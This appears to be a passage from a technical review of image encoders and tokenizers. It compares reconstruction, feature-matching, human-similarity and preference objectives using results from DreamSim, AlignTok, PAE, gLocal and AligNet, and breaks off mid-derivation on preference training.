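If the encoder had room for a second number, it would eventually store the face even at a weight of 0.1. In the simplest linear case, this would take ten times as long as with plain squared error. DreamerV3's encoder also learns from predicting rewards, so it can learn a feature that the policy doesn't use yet, provided the agent has come across the reward.

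In a test with three runs, scores rose faster at the start with the uniform weight than without it. This supports the idea that the uniform weight helps an agent with a poor policy, but doesn't prove that the encoder recovers a feature it would otherwise permanently miss. Hutson and colleagues also changed the task from running to standing partway through training, and the agent adapted quickly. But both tasks use the same simulated walker, so the features needed for standing may already have had weight.

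Rupprecht et al. and Geng et al. avoid the feedback loop by finishing the controller first, but the weights then have the same gaps as the controller. Rupprecht et al. trained one driving agent only among pedestrians who crossed carefully. When they generated scenes that the agent expected to end badly, none showed the car about to hit a person, and in a test with distracted pedestrians the agent ran people over. Weights from such an agent would probably do little to preserve pedestrians in the code.

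The submarine game Seaquest is a partial counterexample. The agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and suffocation was its main cause of death. The autoencoder still reconstructed the oxygen meter, so a feature that a policy misuses doesn't always disappear from the code.

Kim and colleagues avoid this circularity by having a person choose the objects, so the weights don't depend on the policy. But people can also leave things out. In Cheetah Run, they first marked the cheetah but not the ground, and even with perfect masks the agent did worse than DreamerV3 did without distractions. Adding the ground to the mask sped up learning and closed much of the gap. They also point out that in driving, nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance.

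TaskSense learns the weights using a loss term for predicting the action. Even random actions move the cheetah's legs, so the model can learn to attend to them before the policy is any good. When Islam and Huber removed this term, attention became diffuse and scores fell substantially on the two tasks they tested. They acknowledge that the features that help predict an action may not be the ones that matter for earning reward. In Pong, for instance, the flight of an approaching ball is little help in predicting how the paddle has just moved.

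Hutson and colleagues' coloured grids would be a harder test for TaskSense. The grid depends on the previous action, so attending to it would help to predict that action. TaskSense rewards the encoder for information about the last action, whereas policy-shaped prediction penalises the encoder for it. Islam and Huber didn't test TaskSense on such a background.

### What a controller needs and what a person notices

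The details that matter for control may differ from those that matter to a person. On Cheetah Run, TaskSense's attention fell on the legs and left out the torso, and the weights from policy-shaped prediction sometimes highlighted only a rear leg near the ground. That may be sensible for running, but a viewer would surely notice if the cheetah's body were blurred. Similarly, a driving controller needs a pedestrian's position but not the details of their face.

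When Geng and colleagues raised the weight of the action term from 1 to 100, the controller's error hardly changed, but the pixel error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the term. They observe that the decoder then fits its output to the controller rather than to the camera image. People did not judge the copies in any of these controller experiments. Using the same formulas for an encoder meant to serve viewers would require replacing the controller with a network that predicts human judgments, and the weights would be only as good as that network's predictions.

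## Does a better-looking reconstruction mean a better encoder?

Two autoencoders can make equally accurate copies from very different codes. Balestriero and LeCun trained autoencoders in pairs on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. One autoencoder in each pair learned only from squared pixel error. The other had the same architecture and settings, but its loss also included the error of a linear classifier that predicted the class from its code. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but at a given error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The gap also appeared with nonlinear classifiers, so the limits of linear ones don't fully explain it.

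A variant of the toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has a background and two faint features that each have a variance of 0.01, and only one of these features depends on the class. If the code has room for the background and one faint feature, the squared error is 0.01 whichever feature it keeps, but a probe can predict the class only if the code keeps the one that depends on it. With enough room, the code can hold both. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the room needed grows with the resolution of the image and the complexity of its background.

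The extra training signal was the same kind of labels that the probes later had to predict, so the experiment shows that a better code exists at the same error, but not how to find one without knowing the task.

### Separating the encoder from the decoder

When a new loss improves reconstructions, the encoder may have stored more information about the image, or the decoder may have learned to produce better-looking images. The score may also overstate the improvement, as LPIPS does for a tokenizer trained on LPIPS. Researchers can use four checks to tell these cases apart.

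A probe on the frozen encoder tests the code without using the decoder. If the probe succeeds, the code contains the information, but the code may still contain it when the probe fails, in a form the probe can't use, as with the digits in the pixel-trained SVHN codes. A probe also tests only what it was trained to predict, so high accuracy on class labels is no evidence that the code keeps the shape of someone's eyes.

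Training a fresh decoder on the frozen code tests how much of the picture can be recovered from it. For a fair comparison, every code needs the same decoder design and the same training. The code has to stay frozen, because a different decoder can change what the encoder learns. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis*, added attention layers to a VQGAN-type decoder and trained the whole tokenizer. rFID improved from 3.45 to 2.90, but the gFID of a generator trained on the codes worsened from 16.97 to 17.42. In their final design, they froze the encoder and codebook before strengthening the decoder, and gFID improved from 7.83 to 7.55. (InsightTok's decoder-only final stage likewise leaves the code unchanged.)

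A fresh decoder trained against a discriminator may add detail that the code doesn't contain, so squared pixel error is the safer loss for this test. If the decoder is too weak, the reconstruction may be poor even when the code contains the information.

A face recogniser that was not used in training can detect invented detail, because a sharp face of the wrong person gets a low similarity score. But the score measures the encoder and decoder together, and it may not reflect a change in colour that any viewer would notice.

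Only people can say directly which reconstruction looks better. In a blind comparison, they don't know which method made which one. They also need to see the original, or they may prefer a sharp picture of a stranger's face to a slightly blurred picture of the right person's. Their votes still reflect both the encoder and the decoder. To compare the encoders' codes, researchers would have to train a new decoder of the same design for each encoder and show people the reconstructions from those decoders.

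### Matching the code to a pretrained encoder

The usual picture losses reach the encoder only through the decoder. Another remedy acts on the code directly, by making it predict the features of an encoder that has already learned to recognise images:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mu\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(h(z_i),\,r_i(x)\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the code at position $i$, $r_i(x)$ is the frozen pretrained encoder's feature at that position, $h$ is a small network that trains along with the code, and $D$ measures difference.

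In the original toy example, suppose the pretrained encoder's only feature is the face and $D$ is squared error. A one-number code that holds the background has a reconstruction error of 1 and a matching penalty of $\mu$, because $h$ can only predict the average face. A code that holds the face has a reconstruction error of 9 and no penalty. Storing the face therefore gives the lower total loss once $\mu$ exceeds 8, just as it did under region weighting with $w=1+\mu$, but nobody has to mark where the face is. If the pretrained feature indicates only that a face is present, the matching loss doesn't reward the encoder for storing whose face it is.

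The idea has a precursor in feature prediction. Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020), in *Pretraining Image Encoders without Reconstruction via Feature Prediction Loss*, dropped the picture altogether. Their decoder predicted the features that AlexNet computes from the original image, so the loss was

$$E=\sum_k \ell\big(p(x)_k,\;g(f(x))_k\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of AlexNet features and $\ell$ is an ordinary error measure. On the moon-landing frames, predictors located the lander to within 1.92 pixels on average, compared with 1.96 for codes trained with a perceptual loss and 13.76 for codes trained on pixels. On STL-10, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 38% respectively. On SVHN, the perceptual loss was slightly ahead, at 87% to 86%. Feature prediction took between 55% and 75% of the perceptual loss's training time, since nothing had to draw an image.

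Pihlgren and colleagues point out that codes trained this way may not suit image generation, because the loss doesn't measure that. They also tried encoding AlexNet's features instead of the image. Accuracy on SVHN dropped to about 55%, but training had collapsed partway through, so this is only weak evidence against building a code from another network's features.

### Four designs from 2025 and 2026

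Recent tokenizer designs mostly serve diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. A tokenizer that reconstructs images more accurately can be worse for these models. Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, note that storing more numbers at each position improves reconstruction but requires a much larger generator and longer training to generate images of the same quality.

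Their tokenizer, VA-VAE, keeps the usual picture losses and adds a matching loss with two terms. The first compares the direction of each mapped code vector $z'_i$ with that of the pretrained feature $r_i$ at the same position. The second compares relations between positions, and *Vision foundation model Aligned Variational AutoEncode* (2025), an online summary of the method, gives it as

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,\;|\cos(z'_i,z'_j)-\cos(r_i,r_j)|-m\big).$$

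If two patches have similar features in the pretrained encoder, their codes should be similar too. The new loss is zero for mismatches smaller than the margin $m$, so the similarities don't have to match exactly. A ratio of gradient sizes balances this loss against the reconstruction loss, as in VQGAN.

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlignTok* that learning what an image shows is harder than learning to copy it. They therefore start with DINOv2, Meta's predecessor to DINOv3, as the encoder. First they freeze it and train a decoder and an adapter that reduces the 1,024 numbers at each position to 32. They then train everything together, with a preservation loss equal to the squared distance between the new code and the code from the first stage. Finally they freeze the code and refine the decoder.

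*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the representation autoencoder (RAE), which uses the features of a frozen pretrained encoder as the code and trains only the decoder. *RAE-AR* (2026) describes the decoder's loss as the usual mix of absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial term. An RAE's code is not compact, so the generator has to be wide enough to handle it. *VFM-VAE* (2025) also freezes the pretrained encoder but adds a lightweight encoder after it to produce the code.

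The prior-aligned autoencoder (PAE) comes from Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, a different group from the one behind InsightTok. It contains a frozen DINOv2 and a second branch that adds pixel detail to DINOv2's features before they are compressed to 32 numbers per position. Besides the picture losses, it has three terms:

- a structure term, which matches the similarities between positions to those in DINOv2's features;
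- a semantic term, which matches the direction of the code to DINOv2's, both at each position and averaged over the image;
- a continuity term, which adds noise to the code and penalises large changes in the decoded image.

### Reconstruction, probe and generation results

Chen and colleagues compared several tokenizers, using the same generator and amount of training for each. Every code in the table has 32 numbers at each of 256 positions. The probe is a linear classifier for ImageNet classes, and gFID is measured with guidance, a sampling method that pushes each image toward its class.

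| Tokenizer | rFID | Probe accuracy | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.26 | 6.0% | 3.31 |
| VA-VAE, convolutional encoder | 0.28 | 23.0% | 3.13 |
| VA-VAE, same encoder design as AlignTok | 0.37 | 33.6% | 3.16 |
| AlignTok, no preservation loss | 0.33 | 9.5% | 3.05 |
| AlignTok, preservation weight 1 | 0.36 | 35.1% | 2.19 |
| AlignTok, preservation weight 5 | 0.49 | 40.6% | 2.48 |
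| AlignTok, preservation weight 10 | 0.59 | 40.9% | 2.59 |
| AlignTok, weight 1 and refined decoder | 0.26 | 35.1% | 2.17 |

The plain autoencoder and the finished AlignTok have the same rFID, but their probe accuracies are 6.0% and 35.1%. This repeats Balestriero and LeCun's result in large tokenizers, although equal rFID doesn't mean equal pixel error. In the last row, refining the decoder alone lowered rFID from 0.36 to 0.26 without changing the code, so the probe accuracy stayed the same. A reader who looked only at rFID might have credited the encoder with the improvement.

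Probe accuracy doesn't settle which code is better for a generator either. VA-VAE with AlignTok's encoder design comes within two points of AlignTok on the probe but has a much worse gFID. Raising the preservation weight from 1 to 10 improves the probe and worsens both other scores.

The conflict is clearest with longer codes. When the plain autoencoder went from 32 to 64 numbers per position, rFID improved from 0.26 to 0.17, but gFID without guidance worsened from 10.17 to 16.99. The choice of pretrained encoder can have a similar effect. In both AlignTok and PAE, a masked autoencoder, which had learned by reconstruction, gave the best rFID and the worst gFID of the encoders tested.

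The most direct evidence comes from comparing PAE with and without its three extra terms. Adding them made rFID slightly worse, from 0.24 to 0.26, but improved gFID from 7.18 to 1.86. Yue and colleagues conclude that reconstruction quality alone can't explain how useful a tokenizer is. The share of images whose nearest neighbour, judged by its code, belonged to the same class also rose from 19% to 50%.

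Both versions contained a frozen DINOv2, so having a pretrained encoder inside the tokenizer wasn't enough to produce a good code. The continuity term also helped, although it doesn't use DINOv2's features as a target. On its own it lowered gFID to 2.53, slightly further than the semantic term (2.63) or the structure term (2.74). Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the code smoother, and matching DINOv2's features is one way to do that.

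*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), which evaluates 13 public autoencoders, offers an explanation along these lines. A decoder can distinguish images most easily when their codes are far apart. But a diffusion model also produces codes that fall between those of real images, and if that space is empty, the decoder may turn them into unrealistic images. Overlapping codes avoid this problem but make reconstructions less exact. Gu and colleagues explain the conflict differently for codebook tokenizers, whose generators must choose the right entry at each position and so benefit from easily separated codes. The two explanations concern different kinds of generator, so the best kind of code may depend on which one is used.

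A frozen encoder can support good image generation even when its reconstructions are worse. After long training with guidance, RAE reached a gFID of 1.13, against 1.35 for VA-VAE, even though its rFID was twice as high (0.57 against 0.28). Part of that lead came from a larger generator. With one about the size of VA-VAE's, RAE's gFID was 1.41. PAE reached a gFID of 1.03 with an rFID of 0.26, so an encoder can combine good reconstructions with a code that is easy to model.

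### Detail that recognition doesn't need

These results concern generators and class labels, but people may care about other things, such as colour. An encoder trained for recognition has little need to record exact shades. After AlignTok's first stage, which kept DINOv2 frozen, the reconstructions had a noticeable colour shift and an rFID of 1.63. Letting the encoder change in the second stage lowered rFID to 0.36.

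*Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Disentangled Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that directly matching features like DINOv2's inevitably makes the code discard fine structure, because those features summarise an image while a tokenizer has to keep its textures and colours. AlignTok's results partly support this. As the preservation weight rose from 0 to 10, PSNR fell from 26.29 to 22.63, more than doubling the squared error. But "inevitably" seems too strong, since with 64 numbers per position, VA-VAE had a better rFID than the plain autoencoder (0.14 against 0.17). As in Balestriero and LeCun's experiment, a longer code can have room for both kinds of information.

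Some of the missing detail may also be available in other layers of the pretrained encoder. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds that frozen encoders contain low-level detail, and that combining features from the last several layers improves reconstruction. The colour shift in AlignTok's first stage could also come partly from the adapter, which keeps only 32 of 1,024 numbers. A wider adapter or extra layers would not recover detail that the pretrained encoder doesn't capture. *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders* (2026) warns that relying on an external encoder can hurt generalisation, and proposes aligning the code internally instead.

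Recognition features partly match human judgment, as the LPIPS study found, but more accurate classifiers don't always match it better. Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence on human preferences. They trained one text-to-image generator on AlignTok's codes and another on those of the FLUX autoencoder, which makes much more faithful copies (an rFID of 0.10 against 0.44). Three reward models, which are networks trained to predict which images people prefer, all gave higher scores to the generator that used AlignTok (0.56 against 0.16 on ImageReward). These scores are for newly generated pictures, which have no original to match, so a generator can score well even if its codes would lose the identity of a real face.

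There is little evidence about small details in real photographs. Yue and colleagues show selected copies in which PAE preserves thin structures, text and faces better than other tokenizers do. TokBench included VA-VAE but no otherwise identical tokenizer without the matching loss, so its results don't show whether the loss helped or hurt. The missing experiment is to freeze two encoders that differ only in the matching loss, train the same decoder on each with a pixel loss, and have the copies judged by an independent recogniser and by raters who see the original but don't know which encoder was used.

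Even if the code matched the pretrained encoder perfectly, it would reproduce that encoder's measure of image similarity. Where that measure differs from human judgments, the code's would too, unless the pretrained encoder had first been fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

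## What happens when an encoder is fine-tuned on human similarity judgments?

Encoders such as DINOv2 learn from altered copies of images, and others learn from captions or class labels. None of this training uses people's judgments of whether two pictures look alike. To collect such judgments, researchers show someone three images and ask which of two is more like the third, or which of the three is the odd one out. Several groups have fine-tuned pretrained encoders on the answers, and the results depend heavily on what the judgments were about. These encoders have no decoder, so the researchers mostly tested the codes with probes and nearest-neighbour searches.

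### The NIGHTS dataset

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity). In NIGHTS, people compare whole images that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects, whereas the BAPPS judgments behind LPIPS concern distorted copies of small patches. Fu and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each triplet contains a reference image and two variations, all made from the same prompt of the form "An image of a [category]".

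The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and asked online workers which variation was more similar to the reference. Over ten rounds, they dropped every triplet on which the workers disagreed and kept only those with at least six votes. This left 20,019 triplets with six to ten votes each, about seven on average. Some questions included an exact copy of the reference as a choice. About a fifth of participants got at least one of these wrong, and the researchers discarded all their answers.

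The filter was meant to keep judgments that are quick and shared by everyone, but a triplet on which people are evenly split would still get six matching votes about once in 32 tries. The filter also removes most of the cases in which raters have different tastes. NIGHTS probably contains little information about how people judge lettering or small faces, because Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated the images, often garbled both.

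### One triplet in numbers

Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the distances between the reference's code and the codes of the two variations, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two codes. Let $\bar y$ be 1 if people chose the second variation and −1 if they chose the first. Fu and colleagues used a hinge loss with a margin of 0.05:

$$\mathcal L=\max\big(0,\;0.05-\bar y\,(d_0-d_1)\big).$$

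The loss is zero once the variation that people chose is nearer by at least 0.05.

Suppose a code has one number for the background and one for the face, and the reference is $(3,\,1)$. The first variation, $(3,\,-1)$, changes only the face, and the second, $(0.5,\,1)$, changes only the background. Their cosine distances from the reference are 0.20 and 0.29, so the first is nearer. If people chose the second, the loss is about $0.05+0.09=0.14$.

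Multiplying the face number by 1.5 in all three codes raises the first distance to 0.40 and leaves the second at 0.29. The variation that people chose is now nearer by 0.11, so the loss is zero and training on this triplet has no further effect. Squared differences in the face number count 2.25 times as much as before, as they would under a region weight of 2.25.

This only works if the code already contains the face. If it doesn't, training has to change what the encoder extracts from the image. Fu and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small learned correction to some of the weight tables. Each correction is the product of two thin tables, so at their setting of rank 16, a 768 by 768 table needs 24,576 new numbers instead of the 589,824 in a full update. In total they tuned about 0.67% of each encoder's parameters, which worked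 better than tuning all of them.

The resulting similarity measure, DreamSim, joins the codes of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with those of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images. Before fine-tuning, the joined codes agreed with the human votes on 90.8% of test triplets. Agreement rose to 93.4% with a small trained network on top of the frozen encoders, and to 96.2% with LoRA. These figures aren't comparable with those for LPIPS on BAPPS, where raters often disagreed. They also don't measure how DreamSim handles images designed to fool it.

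DreamSim gives more weight to some of the things people notice. Its choices changed more when Fu and colleagues replaced the foreground of test images with noise than when they replaced the background. On real photographs, its choices matched the presence of people better than they matched any other category tested. Fu and colleagues also searched for images whose codes matched that of a target image. The images found with the fine-tuned codes looked closer to the target in colour and shape than those found with the same three encoders before fine-tuning. This is the closest the work comes to a decoder test, but it consists of selected examples.

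### Better at counting, worse at classification

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders to measure similarity. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same training makes encoders more useful for other tasks. They fine-tuned the encoders DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SynCLR, as well as the DreamSim combination, on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets, then froze each one and compared it with its original version. Each comparison in the table is for one encoder, one measure and one dataset.

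| Task | Encoders tested | Comparisons in which fine-tuning helped |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | all six | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same garment in another photo | all six | 18 of 18 |
| Estimating depth | DINO, DINOv2 | 27 of 36 |
| Segmentation | DINO, DINOv2 | 16 of 20 |
| Classifying natural images | all six | 7 of 42 |

For counting, they predicted the number of objects in an image from the images with the nearest codes. CLIP's average error on Clevr-Count, a set of simple rendered scenes, fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81. On CARPK, a dataset of parked cars, it hardly changed, from 52.5 to 52.3. The 36 comparisons include two error measures for the same predictions, so they aren't 36 independent successes. The gains are still consistent, probably because many NIGHTS triplets contain images with different numbers of objects.

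Gains were larger on the garment test, where the combined encoder's top match was correct for 13.5% of photos before fine-tuning and 23.4% after. Sundaram and colleagues also used the encoders to find labeled examples for a vision-language model's prompt. The model classified images more accurately with examples found by the fine-tuned encoders.

Fine-tuning helped DINO more consistently than DINOv2 on depth and segmentation, a difference that the totals don't show. DINO improved in 17 of 18 depth comparisons and all 10 segmentation comparisons. DINOv2 improved in only 10 of 18 and 6 of 10, which is weak evidence of a general benefit. Sundaram and colleagues point out that DINOv2's original training had drawn on several of the test datasets, so fine-tuning on other images may have weakened its fit to them.

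Classification of natural images got worse in 35 of 42 comparisons, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images people find similar may belong to different classes. Two dogs in the same pose, for instance, might be different breeds. Results on medical, satellite and other specialised images were mixed.

More training on the judgments doesn't always help either. In the garment test, accuracy rose quickly but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original encoder's. With batches of 16 triplets, 1,000 steps is only a little more than one pass through the data. For their main results, the researchers trained for up to eight passes and kept the version with the lowest validation loss on the judgments, which wasn't necessarily the best version for retrieval.

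### Different triplets, different results

To test whether the NIGHTS judgments themselves were responsible, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources. The BAPPS triplets contained distorted patches. The THINGS triplets contained photographs of different kinds of object, such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and people had picked the odd one out. The ImageNet triplets relied on class labels instead of human judgments, with two images from one class and one from another.

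Fine-tuning on NIGHTS produced the largest gains in counting and garment retrieval. THINGS made results worse overall, and BAPPS and ImageNet had little effect. NIGHTS also did best on depth and segmentation, where the other sets often made DINO worse. On some of the classification datasets, the original encoder usually did best, and BAPPS or ImageNet triplets often hurt performance less than NIGHTS.

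The ImageNet result suggests that extra training on triplets doesn't explain the gains. The use of generated images probably doesn't either, because SynCLR had already been trained on generated images and still improved. But the datasets differ in both images and labels, so a stricter test would keep the NIGHTS images and replace the human votes with labels from another similarity measure, such as LPIPS.

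### A transform that keeps the original neighbours

Fine-tuning on THINGS can also help, if training preserves what the encoder already knew. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. They converted the similarities $S$ between three images' codes into the probability that a person would group images $a$ and $b$ together and reject the third:

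$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If the similarity is 2 for a dog and a cat, 1 for the dog and a car, and 0 for the cat and the car, the car has a 67% probability of being the odd one out. The alignment loss $\mathcal L_{\text{global}}$ is the average negative log probability of the choices people made.

They left the encoder frozen and learned a linear transform, $z\mapsto Wz+b$, of its code. A "naive" version adds the penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ to the alignment loss, which keeps the weights small. Their main version, gLocal, minimizes

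$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\|W-cI\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. $\mathcal L_{\text{local}}$ compares the similarities among ImageNet images before and after the transform, so that images that were close together stay close.

The choice of penalty matters for features that don't affect the judgments. Suppose the shade of a dog's coat never affects which object people choose. The alignment loss is then the same however the transform scales that feature, so the penalty determines the scale. The naive penalty shrinks the feature toward zero, while the gLocal penalty keeps it at about the average scale. For a large CLIP encoder, the naive transform preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 76.3% for the gLocal transform. Replacing the naive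 penalty with the gLocal penalty, without adding the local loss, raised the figure from 12.2% to 73.7%.

The table gives results for one large CLIP encoder. The classification test provides five labeled examples per class. Anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a given class.

| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
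| Five-example classification | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The naive transform and gLocal matched the human answers equally well, but the naive transform lowered classification accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by 2. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how useful the code is.

The gains were largest for broad categories. gLocal raised the same encoder's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9% on a test with 13 broad groups of objects, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100. Two CLIP encoders trained on other data got slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and encoders trained only to classify ImageNet gained little outside the tests with broad groups. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human answer with a different choice. The transform then either left the code unchanged or made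 it substantially worse, which suggests that the content of the human answers matters.

A linear transform can't add information to the code. If $W$ is invertible, a linear predictor can compute anything from the new code that it could from the old one. The transform changes which features dominate the distances between codes, and this matters most when there are few labeled examples.

### AligNet

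*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, 2025) introduces AligNet, which changes the encoder itself. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers trained a teacher model to imitate them. The teacher is a large pretrained encoder with a linear transform fitted to people's THINGS answers, including how uncertain they were. It predicted 61.7% of held-out choices correctly. Disagreement among people limits the achievable accuracy to an estimated 66.7%.

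They then used the teacher's codes to sort ImageNet images into clusters, and drew triplets from the clusters in which two images tended to be more closely related to each other than to the third. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability for every possible answer. They fine-tuned other encoders to reproduce these probabilities, using as the loss the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An encoder can learn from these probabilities which triplets are ambiguous.

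The teacher can produce as many triplets as training needs, but these add no new evidence about people. All the human judgments are about the original 1,854 objects, and any systematic error in the teacher can spread to every encoder trained on its answers.

To test the result, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments called Levels. Its coarse triplets contain broadly different things, and its fine triplets contain things from the same category. On coarse triplets, the original encoders matched the majority's choice 36.1% to 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. After fine-tuning, all of them matched it 65.7% to 68.6% of the time. This is higher than the 61.9% agreement between people, because a majority's choice is easier to predict than an individual's.

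The gains on fine triplets were smaller. Accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 62.9% before fine-tuning and from 58.9% to 62.9% afterwards. DINO already had the best score on these triplets, and AligNet didn't improve it.

AligNet also improved classification. With one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for every encoder tested, by up to 9.5 points. Results improved too when the training and test images showed different members of the same broad category, such as different kinds of animal.

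### Why the results differ

The features that help an encoder predict human similarity judgments depend on which images people compared. All the images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same prompt, so pose, colour and number help predict the answer, but category rarely does. The objects in a THINGS triplet usually belong to different categories, so predicting the answer depends more on knowing, for example, that a dog and a fish are both animals. Consistent with this, training on NIGHTS helps with counting and garment retrieval, while THINGS-based methods help with broad classes. Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS improved agreement with BAPPS but reduced agreement with THINGS. People apparently don't have a single measure of similarity that an encoder could learn from any one of these datasets.

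The results also depend on how far training moves the encoder. The naive and gLocal transforms learned from the same judgments, but the naive transform damaged classification while gLocal improved it. Sundaram and colleagues' THINGS run had no term to preserve the original neighbours and used only a small fraction of the available answers, so its poor results don't contradict those of gLocal. LoRA limits how much the weights can change, but the decline after 1,000 steps suggests that this limit isn't enough by itself. *Beginning with You* (2025) avoids the problem by training the image encoder of a CLIP-type model on NIGHTS before its main task, so there is no earlier knowledge to lose. The later training could, however, erase some of what the encoder learned from the judgments.

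The tests also differ. AligNet's main classification test provides one example per class, so the result depends almost entirely on how the code arranges images. Sundaram and colleagues trained their probes on many more labeled images. A probe with plenty of data can extract the useful features from a poorly arranged code, so a better arrangement helps less, and any loss of detail is more likely to show. The losses with NIGHTS and the gains with AligNet could both be real even if the two methods changed the code in similar ways. Testing both encoders with the same probes, trained on one example per class and then on many, would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

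If the judgments determine what the encoder learns, people should judge the features that matter for the intended use. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, did this for social scenes. They collected over 49,000 odd-one-out judgments about 250 three-second videos of everyday actions and fine-tuned several encoders on them. Agreement with people improved on unseen videos, and linear probes predicted attributes such as intimacy and communication better than before. In the examples they examined, the encoders' attention also shifted from the background to the people and their actions. This conference abstract gives no effect sizes, but it directly reports that training on judgments can make the features people notice easier to read from an encoder's output. For faces and text in still images, the equivalent would be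 triplets of images that differ in one person's expression or one word on a sign.

### Are the features easier for people to understand?

A code that matches human judgments might also be easier for people to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understood the features of six encoders. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each code as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Participants studied images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

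On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an encoder trained on class labels scored 86. Four newer encoders of similar size scored between 71 (DINOv2) and 79.7 (CLIP). Encoders that agreed better with the coarse judgments in THINGS tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.84). Agreement with the finer judgments in NIGHTS did not correlate significantly with the scores (−0.41, p = 0.42). The written descriptions showed the same pattern.

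*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that fine-grained agreement is high for all the encoders tested. A measure on which encoders hardly differ can't explain much of the difference in their interpretability scores, even if fine judgments are useful for interpretability.

The evidence for coarse judgments is also limited. It comes from one of many correlations the researchers tested, using six encoders they had not fine-tuned on similarity judgments. Coarse agreement on the Levels dataset had a weaker correlation that wasn't significant. How tightly a feature's activity is confined to one part of the image was a better predictor than any measure of agreement, with a correlation of 0.91.

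The AligNet results are also hard to reconcile with this pattern. Before fine-tuning, an encoder trained on class labels had the lowest coarse agreement on Levels, and DINOv2 had the highest. In the interpretability study, the label-trained encoder was the easiest to understand, and DINOv2 was among the hardest. The two label-trained encoders may be different networks, or the two groups may have measured agreement differently. Colin and colleagues suggest that training on odd-one-out judgments could make encoders easier to interpret. Researchers could test this directly by running the clicking task on the same encoder before and after AligNet.

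## What happens when an encoder is trained on which output people prefer?

An encoder trained on preference comparisons gets no direct information about what images share, because each comparison records only which of two outputs a person finds better. A similarity judgment would show which images belong close together. Quality is not a reliable guide to similarity, since two equally good pictures can have nothing in common, and two nearly identical portraits can differ greatly in quality if one has a misplaced eye.

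Most large collections of comparisons cover newly generated images. Someone enters a prompt, a generator produces several images, and a person picks the one they prefer. Researchers use these choices to train reward models, which score each image. These models usually start from an encoder pretrained on images and text, so they provide most of the evidence on how preferences change an encoder.

### How a choice changes the encoder

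Let $r_w$ be the score of the preferred image and $r_l$ the score of the other. The Bradley-Terry model turns their difference into the probability of the choice the person made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log P.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect it.

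Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the code, $r=u\cdot z$. The gradients that reach the two codes are then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}}{\partial z_w}=-(1-P)\,u,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}}{\partial z_l}=(1-P)\,u.$$

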